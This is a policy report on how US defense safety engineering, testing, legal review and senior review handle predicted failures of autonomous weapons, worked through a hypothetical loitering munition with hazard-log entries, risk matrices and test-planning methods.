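# What Evidence Defense Testing Demands Before Acting on Predicted Failures of Autonomous Weapons

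## Predicted failures and the bodies that judge them

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Engineers and researchers often predict that such a weapon could fail in ways nobody has yet seen it fail. In the United States, four official procedures can take up such a prediction. Safety engineers can record the predicted failure as a hazard, testers can test for it, lawyers can weigh it in a legal review, and senior Pentagon officials can refuse to field the weapon because of it. Whether any of them will act depends on how much evidence comes with the prediction and who has to supply the remaining evidence.

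The main American rulebook is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that, contrary to news reports, the directive does not ban the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the military was doing so.

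### Terms

People use "autonomous weapon" loosely, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* lists several related labels that they routinely mix up. The Department of Defense classifies a weapon by whether a person or the weapon picks the target. A homing missile that a soldier fires at one tank she has chosen is semi-autonomous. A munition that she launches to strike any tank of a given model inside a ten-kilometer square is autonomous, because the munition chooses which tank to hit. A model of tank is too broad to count as a "specific target group" under the Department's directive. A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles on its own while a sailor stands ready to stop it is also autonomous, and the Department calls this kind "operator-supervised".

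An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, software in a US Patriot air-defense battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. The Department's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so a strike that hits the intended vehicle can still count if it also destroys the apartment block behind it.

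"Failure" is broader than "unintended engagement" and covers any loss of intended function. The Department's list of possible causes includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A munition that loses its radio link and drops harmlessly into a field has failed without any unintended engagement. The Department defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon that never fires would be safe but would not meet those objectives.

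Verification and validation (V&V) are usually paired. Engineers verify a system by checking that it was built to its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification fits the purpose. A weapon can therefore pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a munition's specification requires it to abort whenever it cannot locate its target to within 50 meters. Engineers verify this by feeding it bad position data and checking that it aborts. They validate it by asking whether 50 meters is tight enough in a village where the permitted area ends at the main street.

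Testing is also either developmental or operational. Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults and check the system against its specification. For example, engineers might fly a prototype over a range, cut its radio link at a known point and log how far its position estimate drifts. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction to all the services, defines operational testing as trials of the production version, or something close to it, with typical military users under realistic combat conditions. An ordinary infantry unit would launch the munition while someone jammed it, with plywood tanks in the target area. The contractor's staff may take part only as much as they would in a real deployment, so that the designers can't give their product extra help during the trial.

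### Grades of support

The evidence for a predicted failure ranges from physical wreckage to a paragraph of reasoning. Four grades are enough to sort these predictions, though the scale is unofficial.

1. Argument only. An accidental war between two autonomous forces, each answering the other's moves faster than any officer can step in, belongs about here. The case for it leans on an analogy with trading programs that have sent share prices into sudden falls, and nobody has watched weapons do it.
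2. Shown in simulation, in a laboratory or in another system. In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. A weapon with a learned recognizer might be open to the same kind of trick.
3. Seen in a test of this system. The defense analyst Paul Scharre has told how Marines got past a person-detecting system in a Pentagon research trial, some by somersaulting and some by hiding under a cardboard box. Its developers had trained it on people walking.
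4. Seen in service. The Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado is a case of this.

At grades 3 and 4, somebody has already seen the failure, so the only prediction left is whether it will happen again. Each grade applies to one system, so the Patriot case is grade 4 for Patriot but at best grade 2 for a munition that another company designs twenty years later. Grades measure evidence, not likelihood. A failure supported only by argument may still be common in conditions that no tester has tried.

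Predictions that involve several steps are hard to grade. Laboratories may have demonstrated each step separately, though nobody has seen them occur in sequence. The grade should apply to the whole sequence, because the predicted strike on the wrong target requires every step.

### The four procedures

System safety is the engineering work of finding hazards and reducing their risk. The program manager, the government official in charge of developing and buying the weapon, runs it with the contractor. Their guide is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard numbered MIL-STD-882E; GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalog entry, lists an amended edition of September 2023 as current. The standard defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to death, injury, damage or loss, and the word "potential" means that a failure can count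 before anyone has seen it. Staff find hazards by systematic analysis and need not wait for an accident. They log each one, rate its severity and probability, and look for ways to design it out or, failing that, to add safeguards, warnings or training. Before the weapon exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must formally accept the remaining risk. The standard defines acceptable risk, roughly, as whatever risk that official is willing to accept. The exposure cannot go ahead without the official's signature, but once the official signs, the program continues with the hazard still in it.

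Several bodies share responsibility for test and evaluation (T&E). Program managers and contractors carry out developmental tests, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains that office's advice on weapons that work with few or no human operators. Each military department has a separate agency that runs operational tests and reports to the head of the service rather than to the program manager. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing, approves the test plans of major and specially designated programs, and reports independently on the results.

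Testers can force a change of plan, and a bad result can send a weapon back for repairs, but testers do not decide whether to buy it. For a major program, initial operational testing must support the decision to start full-rate production, but another official makes that decision. DOT&E's office has also shrunk. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that a government watchdog found staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The Pentagon then stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Officials defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes.

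A weapons review is a legal check of whether a new weapon, or its use, would break international law. The military department that wants the weapon must see that its lawyers carry one out, and the lawyers must cover domestic law too. Where a weapon also needs senior approval, the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on the legal review. Under the directive, department heads may support only systems that are consistent with applicable law, so a finding that a weapon is unlawful ought to end the matter. A finding that it is lawful only in certain uses would restrict how commanders employ it. (The Congressional Research Service puts the phrase "weapons review process" to a different use, for the testing that the directive prescribes.)

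Senior review applies only to autonomous weapons, with exceptions that include several kinds of operator-supervised defense against attacking missiles, vehicles and the like. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding (placing it into operational use). The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for fielding. All three must agree, so any one of them can stop the weapon, and in the directive's flow chart a refusal leads to a box reading "Do not develop or field the system." Of the four procedures, this one has the clearest power to halt a weapon. However, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review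 in cases of urgent military need, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any such waiver.

### Who has to prove what

Before approval, the developer must provide evidence that the weapon works. The Department of Defense directive calls for testing and verification and validation (V&V) to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, keep its engagements within the intended time and area, and be robust enough to limit both the number of failures and the harm they cause. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient". Reviewers can withhold approval if the evidence is too weak, without anyone having to show that the weapon would fail.

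The directive does not specify what a critic, inside or outside government, would have to show to get a weapon changed or halted because of a predicted failure. After fielding, it relies on monitoring for changes in the weapon's design, surroundings, data inputs or use. The Department of Defense instruction lists similar reasons for follow-on testing: modifications, observed loss of performance, and new missions, environments or threats. A critic may well argue that nothing has changed and the flaw was there all along, but neither document provides an obvious way to raise that argument.

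A predicted failure fares better under system safety. The Department of Defense standard allows for new hazards to be discovered after fielding through accident reports, user feedback, experience with similar systems "or other sources", and an analyst's memo could presumably be one of those. A newly discovered hazard needs a new formal acceptance of risk, but once that is signed, the weapon may stay in service unchanged.

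Before a weapon is approved, the lack of an observed failure may only mean that nobody has looked for one, and the developer is expected to fill that gap. Once the weapon is with the troops, the same lack of an observed failure becomes a reason to take no action.

Asking critics for evidence has some merit, because an inventive analyst can think up failures faster than any range can test for them, each trial uses up munitions and months, and troops may meanwhile go without a weapon they need. But outside critics have limited access to evidence. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI, requires program managers to give the government's testers the model's training data and technical specifications. Outside critics have no such right, and the end of the public test reports leaves them with even less evidence to use. Only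 the developer or the military can produce grade 3 evidence, so it would be fairer to ask outside critics for a prediction specific enough to test and leave the testing to whoever holds the weapon.

### A hypothetical munition

In a hypothetical case, a US service plans to buy 500 loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle an area until they find a target. The operator draws an approved area on a map and names a class of target, such as armored vehicles. A learned target recognizer, a program trained on labeled images, then picks out individual vehicles. Because the munition selects its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon system. It needs senior review because its job is to hunt vehicles rather than defend a base or ship.

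An analyst studies the design and predicts that if the munition loses its radio link while decoys are present, it will select a target outside its approved area. She reasons that jamming would cut the link, so the operator could no longer correct the munition's estimate of its position. The decoys would keep it circling longer, because the recognizer returns to each one before rejecting it, and the error in the position estimate would grow during that time. The recognizer would then select a real vehicle, or something resembling one, that is outside the boundary but that the munition locates just inside it.

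No one has seen this happen. Jamming and decoys are common in war, and both are on the directive's list of causes of failure, but only an argument supports the full sequence, so it is grade 1. Reading the code would not settle the question, because the recognizer's behavior comes from its training and the size of the position error depends on the flight. The analyst also does not know how often the steps would coincide. If they coincided once in 500 flights under those conditions, and the service used the whole lot that way, it should expect about one such selection.

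Under the directive, a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the intended area must either break off or get further input from its operator. In the situation the analyst describes, the link is dead, so the munition cannot get that input and must break off. She claims it won't, because it will calculate that it never left the area. If it then strikes the vehicle, and the vehicle is a farmer's truck, that is an unintended engagement.

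The service has not yet fielded the munition, so for now the burden is on the developer. The analyst sends her memo to the program manager.

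## Recording a predicted failure as a hazard

The program manager now has the analyst's memo and must decide whether it belongs in the program's record of hazards. The program must keep this record because the 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive requires each service to build system safety into autonomous weapons according to the department's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012).

Most of the 2012 text still applies. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, listed the September 2023 amendment's additions, which mainly concern civilians. The amendment defines civilian harm and includes civilian-harm requirements among the examples of what a program must write into its specifications. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment had called for safety reviews to cover features such as "pre-planned post-launch abort", which is close to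 what the loitering munition needs. Hales listed no change to the rating tables.

A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said the Air Force would write an edition F if the group recommended one and a standards council approved. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated May 1, still cites edition E.

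### How an entry gets into the record

The program identifies hazards in the second of the standard's eight steps, after documenting its general approach to safety. Staff review the hardware, software, human-machine interfaces, intended use and operating environment, along with accident data and lessons from similar systems. They record what they find in a hazard tracking system, a log that both the contractor and the government can open. Later steps cover rating, reducing and accepting the risk, and the program keeps the log up to date for the rest of the weapon's life.

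Each entry must name the hazard and the "mishap" (the standard's word for an accident) it could lead to. The entry also includes risk ratings, possible and chosen fixes, the hazard's current status, proof that the fixes reduced the risk, and any formal acceptance. None of these fields requires the date or place of a failure. Under one optional task, the contractor starts listing hazards shortly after concept work begins, before there is a weapon that could fail. A prediction backed only by argument can therefore go into the log.

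The required fields omit the causal factor, meaning the mechanism that triggers the hazard. It appears only in optional tasks, each of which the government must specify by number in the contract. A program that bought only the minimum could validly record "munition selects a target outside its approved area" without mentioning jamming or decoys, and a tester reading the entry would not know what conditions to create.

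### Severity, probability and who signs

Staff rate each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is. The Department of Defense standard has four severity categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the listed results. (The standard also lists degrees of environmental damage.)

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
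| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no days of work | Under $100,000 |

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, "eliminated", for hazards that a design change has removed. Training and warnings cannot qualify a hazard for that sixth level. The numbers below come from an appendix that programs do not have to follow, but a program must record whatever numbers it uses. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

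| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

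The program chooses the unit for these rates. The appendix's suggestions include the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours and miles driven. The bands are also uneven in width. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so a weapon that kills the wrong person once in 2,000 firings gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000.

Under the standard, staff should generally use good frequency data when they exist and otherwise choose a probability level from its verbal description. "Improbable", for instance, means "so unlikely, it can be assumed occurrence may not be experienced". The standard sets no minimum of evidence for choosing "Improbable", although it is the most convenient level for a program short of time.

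A hazard's risk level determines who can accept it. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programs, and High risks go to the service's top acquisition official. Fielding decisions must also address every Serious and High risk. No level is too high to accept, and even a frequent, catastrophic hazard needs only a more senior official's signature. Still, a Pentagon working group that considered replacing MIL-STD-882E with an industry standard rejected the replacement, Hales reported, partly because it did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

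Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree. The rule makes sense for a faulty ejection seat, which endangers its users. But much of the danger from an autonomous munition falls on people near the target, who have no representative in the process.

### Why software follows a different route

Engineers can often measure how often hardware fails. If 3 out of 10,000 fuzes are duds, the next 10,000 from the same line will probably contain about as many. But a software flaw can produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and how often they arise depends on where the weapon goes and what the enemy does. Under the Department of Defense standard, staff may not rate software on severity and probability alone, because a software function's chance of failure "cannot be based on historical data".

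The categories depend instead on how much control the software has. Category 1 software controls potentially dangerous hardware with no planned way for a person or another system to intervene safely. Category 2 software also has control, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. Category 3 software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and redundant protections are in place. Category 4 software only informs an operator's decisions, and category 5 software has no bearing on safety.

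The category and severity together determine a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5. The index sets the level of rigor, the amount of analysis and testing the software must receive. The second column below shows the index for software whose failure could kill someone.

| Index | Software whose failure could kill | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Categories 1 and 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
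| 2 | Category 3 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Category 4 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None (used for less severe outcomes) | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | Category 5 | None | None |

The last column helps an analyst whose prediction rests only on argument. If a program has skipped or not finished the work for index 1 software, staff must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment so that the service's top acquisition official can accept a High risk. The analyst only has to point out that the program has not completed the required analysis, without proving that the munition will misbehave.

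Her advantage shrinks once the program can claim to have done the work, though that claim may mean little for a learned recognizer. The standard defines software to include data, so the millions of numbers the recognizer acquired in training count as software, but no engineer can tell how the recognizer will behave by reading them. For detailed guidance on software analysis, the standard refers readers to a handbook from 2010, before deep neural networks became the usual way to recognize objects in images.

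Specialists have noticed the problem. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a webinar announcement about an Army safety office's work, says that the techniques and criteria for judging software "need adaptation". *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from a road-vehicle safety standard, on the grounds that the military standard gives little detail on how to match fixes to levels of risk.

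### What the methods of prediction miss

Someone has to think of a failure before anyone can log it. If the contract names no method of analysis, the contractor picks one and asks the program manager to approve it. Three methods are common, and each would treat the analyst's scenario differently.

In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences up to the whole system. For the munition's radio, one line might read "no signal received; operator cannot send abort". The method covers broken parts thoroughly, but it usually considers them one at a time, and in the analyst's scenario nothing is broken. The radio works but is being jammed, the navigation unit drifts no faster than its specification allows, and the recognizer may have correctly identified an armored vehicle. The engineer can write "misidentifies object" for the recognizer,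 but every recognizer can do that, so the entry gives a tester very little information.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The engineer starts with the unwanted event, an engagement outside the approved area, and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. This suits the analyst's scenario because the tree can show that the failure requires a lost link, decoys and a large position error together. The engineer can also use the tree to calculate the event's probability, but the result can mislead. Suppose jamming affects one flight in ten and decoys appear on one flight in ten. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one flight in a hundred. But an enemy unit that has a jammer probably has decoys too and uses them together, so the true figure could be close to one in ten. The branch for the recognizer's own mistakes also needs its error rate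 in battlefield conditions, which nobody has measured.

In system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, the engineer lists the commands that each controller can give and asks when each would be dangerous: when given, when not given, when given too early or too late, and when stopped too soon or continued too long. The first question, applied to "select target", leads almost directly to the analyst's prediction. Selecting a target is dangerous when the munition's position error is larger than its distance from the boundary, even if no part has broken. The method does not produce a probability, though, so its findings are hard to place in the risk matrix.

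None of the three can examine the recognizer's internals. They can establish that mistaking a truck for a tank would be dangerous and describe what would follow, but they cannot predict which trucks the recognizer will mistake, or at what angle or in what light. Someone has to run it on a great many images to find that out. A log entry about learned software will therefore often have a gap in its causal path that only testing can fill.

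### Screening out idle conjectures

A program manager might object that if every conjecture is logged, engineers will spend time on far-fetched ones and overlook the fault that matters. The usual reply is that analysts can keep the log to a reasonable size by asking how bad the result would be and whether they can state a causal path to it.

The first question rules out few predicted failures of weapons. Almost any wrong engagement could kill someone, so nearly every predicted failure in target selection counts as catastrophic, and even an improbable catastrophic failure is rated Medium.

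Requiring a causal path is a better filter, because an engineer can check each step of the analyst's memo against the design. A memo warning that "the AI might turn on friendly troops" gives the engineer nothing to check, so the program can fairly send it back and ask how that would happen. A causal path also lets staff combine entries. Jamming, a corrupted map file and a badly drawn boundary are different causes of the same hazard, an engagement outside the approved area. Because a munition can hurt people in a limited number of ways, a hundred conjectures might be reduced to a dozen entries.

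Strictly requiring a causal mechanism is a problem for learned software, because researchers often see what the software does before they can explain it. In 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and they were still debating the cause years later. A sensible rule would require a causal mechanism when a prediction rests on argument alone, and waive the requirement when someone has already observed the effect, even in another system. To apply such a rule, a program needs to put it in the contract, because the Department of Defense standard does not require programs to record causes.

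The objection is stronger against analyzing hazards than against logging them, because logging one may take an hour, while investigating one can take months. A long log is harmless if someone works through it, but a British case shows that it can do harm when nobody does.

### The British safety case

Britain requires more of the developer. Under Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's safety management standard, the contractor produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) ties safety case reports, where they apply, to the approval points in a system's life.

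In principle, this helps someone with a prediction. A failure that nobody thought of does not appear in an American hazard log. But a British developer has to defend a general claim, such as "the munition will not engage anything outside its approved area", and would have to answer the analyst's memo challenging that claim or narrow the claim.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets extra rules for AI. Confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it, and whoever owns the risk must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is good enough. Because AI can be unpredictable and opaque, project teams must weigh it against existing technology. Where the risk is major or worse, they should also record why they chose AI.

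The rules let a team "tailor" a requirement it cannot meet, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. In practice, missing evidence may therefore become a risk that someone in authority accepts, much as it does in the United States.

A safety case can also fail completely. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, most likely because fuel had reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years earlier. In his 2009 review of the loss, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the production of that safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency,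 and cynicism".

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had been flying for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. The log included the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft, but the assessors had badly underestimated it, relying on the fleet's record instead of analysing whether such a fire could start.

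The Nimrod crash alone cannot show that safety cases work worse than hazard logs, and nobody can count the crashes that safety cases have prevented. Much of what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case also went wrong in its hazard log, and an American program keeps a hazard log too. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them.

AI gives an assessor less to inspect than an aircraft like the Nimrod, whose assessors could at least have looked at the duct. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025), a notice from the regulator that Britain created after the Nimrod review, warns that AI may bring risks that are "difficult to quantify" in a safety case. The regulator cannot yet prescribe a remedy without "architectural mitigation", which in practice means building the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes.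 The regulator's earlier *MAA RN 2024/01* (2024) attributed the lack of specific standards to the pace of the technology.

### The munition's entry

The program manager decides to log the analyst's prediction. The contract includes the optional hazard-tracking task, so the entry can include causes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Munition selects a target outside its approved area |
| Causal factors | Jamming cuts the radio link; decoys prolong the search; position error grows unnoticed |
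| Mishap | Munition strikes a civilian vehicle |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Probability | Unknown |
| Status | Open |

Severity is easy to assign, because the strike could kill whoever is in the vehicle. Although the munition is meant to kill, killing a farmer by mistake would be a mishap, because the standard's definition covers events that cause unintentional death.

Probability is much harder to assign. The earlier guess was that one flight in 500 would fail under jamming and among decoys. If each of those failures kills someone, the hazard is "occasional" and the risk is High. But if only one flight in ten meets those conditions and the program counts all flights, the rate falls to one in 5,000, the hazard becomes "remote", and the risk drops to Serious. The rating is also unclear at one in 500, which means about one death across the whole lot. For a whole fleet, the standard describes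 an occasional hazard as one that "will occur several times" and a remote hazard as one that is unlikely but "can reasonably be expected to occur". One death fits the remote description better, which would make the risk Serious even though the numerical rate makes it High.

Nobody has ever seen this failure, but that isn't enough to rate it "improbable". The rating means less than one in a million, and the service is buying 500 munitions, too few to demonstrate a rate that low by flying them. If the program used that rating anyway, the risk would be Medium, and the program manager could accept it without asking anyone else.

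The software rules don't allow this shortcut. Nobody can stop the munition when the link is down, so its targeting software belongs in category 1. A catastrophic hazard gets index 1 in both category 1 and category 2, so the contractor would not change the index by arguing for category 2 on the grounds that the operator can abort the attack while the link is working. The log must show a High risk until the program has analyzed the requirements, architecture, design and code and done in-depth safety testing.

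Meanwhile, the engineers go down the standard's list of fixes, from the most effective kind to the least.

- The munition could give up its attack as soon as it loses the link. That would remove the hazard, but any enemy with a jammer could then defeat the weapon.
- The munition could stay farther inside its boundary the longer it goes without a good position fix. This reduces the risk if the munition's estimate of its own error is right.
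- An independent timer could end the attack a few minutes after the link is lost. If the position error grows by ten meters a minute and planners leave a 50-meter margin, a four-minute limit keeps the error inside the margin.
- A warning to the operator would achieve little, because without a link she cannot act on it.
- Training could teach operators to draw areas well away from villages. For a catastrophic hazard, programs should avoid relying on training alone.

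The timer looks best because it uses neither the recognizer nor the position estimate, so it would still work if both were wrong. The standard's optional guidance on software rates a defect partly by how many independent safeguards could still prevent it from causing a disaster. The risk is High with no safeguards, Serious with one, and Medium with two. The existing boundary check does not count because it relies on the same faulty position estimate. The timer would count, so it could lower the risk to Serious once the required analysis and testing were complete.

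The program manager can fund that work or ask the service's top acquisition official to accept a High risk. She decides to fund it, and the testers now have to work out how to cause a failure that nobody has seen.

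## Planning tests for a failure nobody has seen

The testers start from one entry in the hazard log: the munition may select a target outside its approved area when its radio link is jammed and decoys are present. Testers usually check that a weapon meets its specification, but here they have to try to make the munition violate it, and nobody knows how often, if ever, this would happen.

### What the directive requires testers to look for

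Section 3 of the 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive covers testing in a single page. It applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including small, hurried purchases, whichever acquisition route the program takes and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it.

The services must put these weapons through realistic developmental and operational testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The Department of Defense manual on testing AI defines emergent behavior as unexpected, unprogrammed behavior that arises when simple components interact. The analyst's prediction fits that definition well because no single part of the munition is at fault. But the requirement is hard to follow literally. Testers cannot write a test for behavior that nobody has anticipated, so they can only run the weapon through many conditions and study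 what it does.

The weapon must also work against adaptive adversaries, meaning enemies who change their tactics once they have seen it in action. A fair trial of the munition would let an opposing team watch a few flights and then move its decoys, instead of having a range crew set out the same six plywood tanks every morning. Elsewhere, the directive limits this requirement to "realistic and practicable" countermeasures. That gives a program grounds to leave out exotic ones, but it would be hard to justify leaving out jammers and plywood decoys.

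Two further rules concern AI. Testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a program whose requirements don't include jamming and decoys together could pass without being tested against the combination. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data, which makes sense as a rule only if some failures will get past the tests.

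After initial operational testing, every change to the weapon needs enough new testing to show that its critical safety features still work. Testers look in particular for new "operating states", the directive's term for the variables that describe what the system is doing. A "state transition matrix" records which states can follow which. For the hypothetical munition it might look like this:

| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To abort |
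|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | – |

Suppose an update lets the munition go back from "abort" to "search" when its radio link returns. That changes one "No" in the bottom row to a "Yes", and DOT&E may then order a new operational test of the whole weapon. If an update adds a new state, such as waiting on a rooftop with the engine off, DOT&E can order tests designed for that state.

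The matrix is good for catching changes in the weapon's logic, but it would miss the failure the analyst predicted. In her scenario, the munition goes from "search" to "attack", which the matrix allows, but does so in the wrong place. Retraining the recognizer could also change which vehicles the munition attacks without altering any cell in the matrix. The general duty to check safety features still applies because retraining is a change, but the directive leaves the amount of checking to judgment.

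### Detailed rules for AI, and advice

Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a slide briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. Because the guidebooks are optional, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concentrated on policies in its review *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

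The binding document for operational tests is the Department of Defense manual, which took effect in December 2024. Several of its rules would help the analyst:

- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and it must include examples unlike the training data.
- Test plans must allow for surroundings that could push the system outside its expected limits.
- The test strategy must include simulation, partly to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions".
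- Testers must define what counts as adequate testing. One suggested measure is whether the combinations of features found in the real environment also appear in the test data.

By that last measure, a library of a thousand flights with jamming and a thousand with decoys would still be inadequate for the munition if no flight had both.

The manual is written mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, as the munition's recognizer did. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The Department intends to cover both once test procedures mature. If the munition had learned its search tactics by trial and error, Section 3 of the directive would still apply to it, but the manual's detailed rules would not.

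The guidebooks discuss the difficulty more openly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Generalizing from one test to the next is risky because small changes in input can change the output, the models are opaque, and their behavior depends in complicated ways on the training data. For example, a recognizer that rejects a decoy at noon may accept it at dusk. This guidebook, too, leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

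### Choosing a method

An autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems. Fifteen factors with four settings each give 4¹⁵ combinations, or about 1.1 billion, and 20 factors give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone. At ten flights a day, testing each of the 1.1 billion combinations once would take nearly 300,000 years.

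The guidebook lists 15 methods that help with coverage but does not claim they are enough to guarantee success. For a predicted failure, testers have to choose mainly among designed experiments, simulation, adversarial testing, fault injection and run-time limits.

In a designed experiment, a statistician picks the conditions for each flight so that a small number of flights gives information about many factors. With 20 factors at four settings each, a few dozen flights can include every possible pair of settings, and a few hundred can include every possible triple. The failure the analyst predicted needs at least three things at once: a dead link, decoys, and a vehicle not far outside the boundary. A 30-flight plan built around pairs would have only about a 40 percent chance of including that triple by luck, but a tester who has read her memo can add it. Designed experiments also show how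 much each factor matters better than the other methods do. But they leave out any factor that nobody listed, so one good use for predictions, even vague ones, is to add factors to the list.

A simulator can run tens of thousands of missions overnight, including missions too rare or dangerous to fly. Instead of sampling missions, software can also search for failures by starting from a mission in which the munition almost strayed and adjusting the wind, the decoys and the timing until it does stray. But a simulation contains only what its programmers put in. If they assumed that position error grows steadily, no number of runs will reveal that it sometimes jumps. The Department of Defense manual therefore tells testers to combine real systems with simulated ones, for instance by flying a real munition and feeding virtual decoys to its recognizer.

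In adversarial testing, capable people try to make the weapon fail. The Marines who somersaulted past the Pentagon's person-detector found a weakness this way that a designed experiment would probably have missed, because nobody had listed somersaulting as a factor. But the result depends on who is on the team and how long they have. A team that fails to break the weapon may only have run out of ideas. When a team does break it, the success rate is a poor estimate of how often the weapon would fail in typical conditions, because the team was looking for the worst case. The Department of Defense guidebook does not include adversarial testing among the 15 methods it recommends for coverage, which seems right, because adversarial testing is better for pursuing a suspicion than for surveying a range of conditions.

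Fault injection creates the effect of a fault without its cause. An engineer adds 60 meters of error to the position reading and watches what the munition does, rather than jamming the navigation unit and waiting for the error to grow. She can repeat this on a bench as often as she likes, for almost nothing. The test shows what happens if the error reaches 60 meters, but not whether it ever would. Engineers can therefore test the analyst's prediction in two parts. One test can measure how fast the error grows under jamming, and another can show whether the boundary check catches it, without waiting for jamming to produce the error. The guidebook warns that injected faults may not capture the full complexity of the real world.

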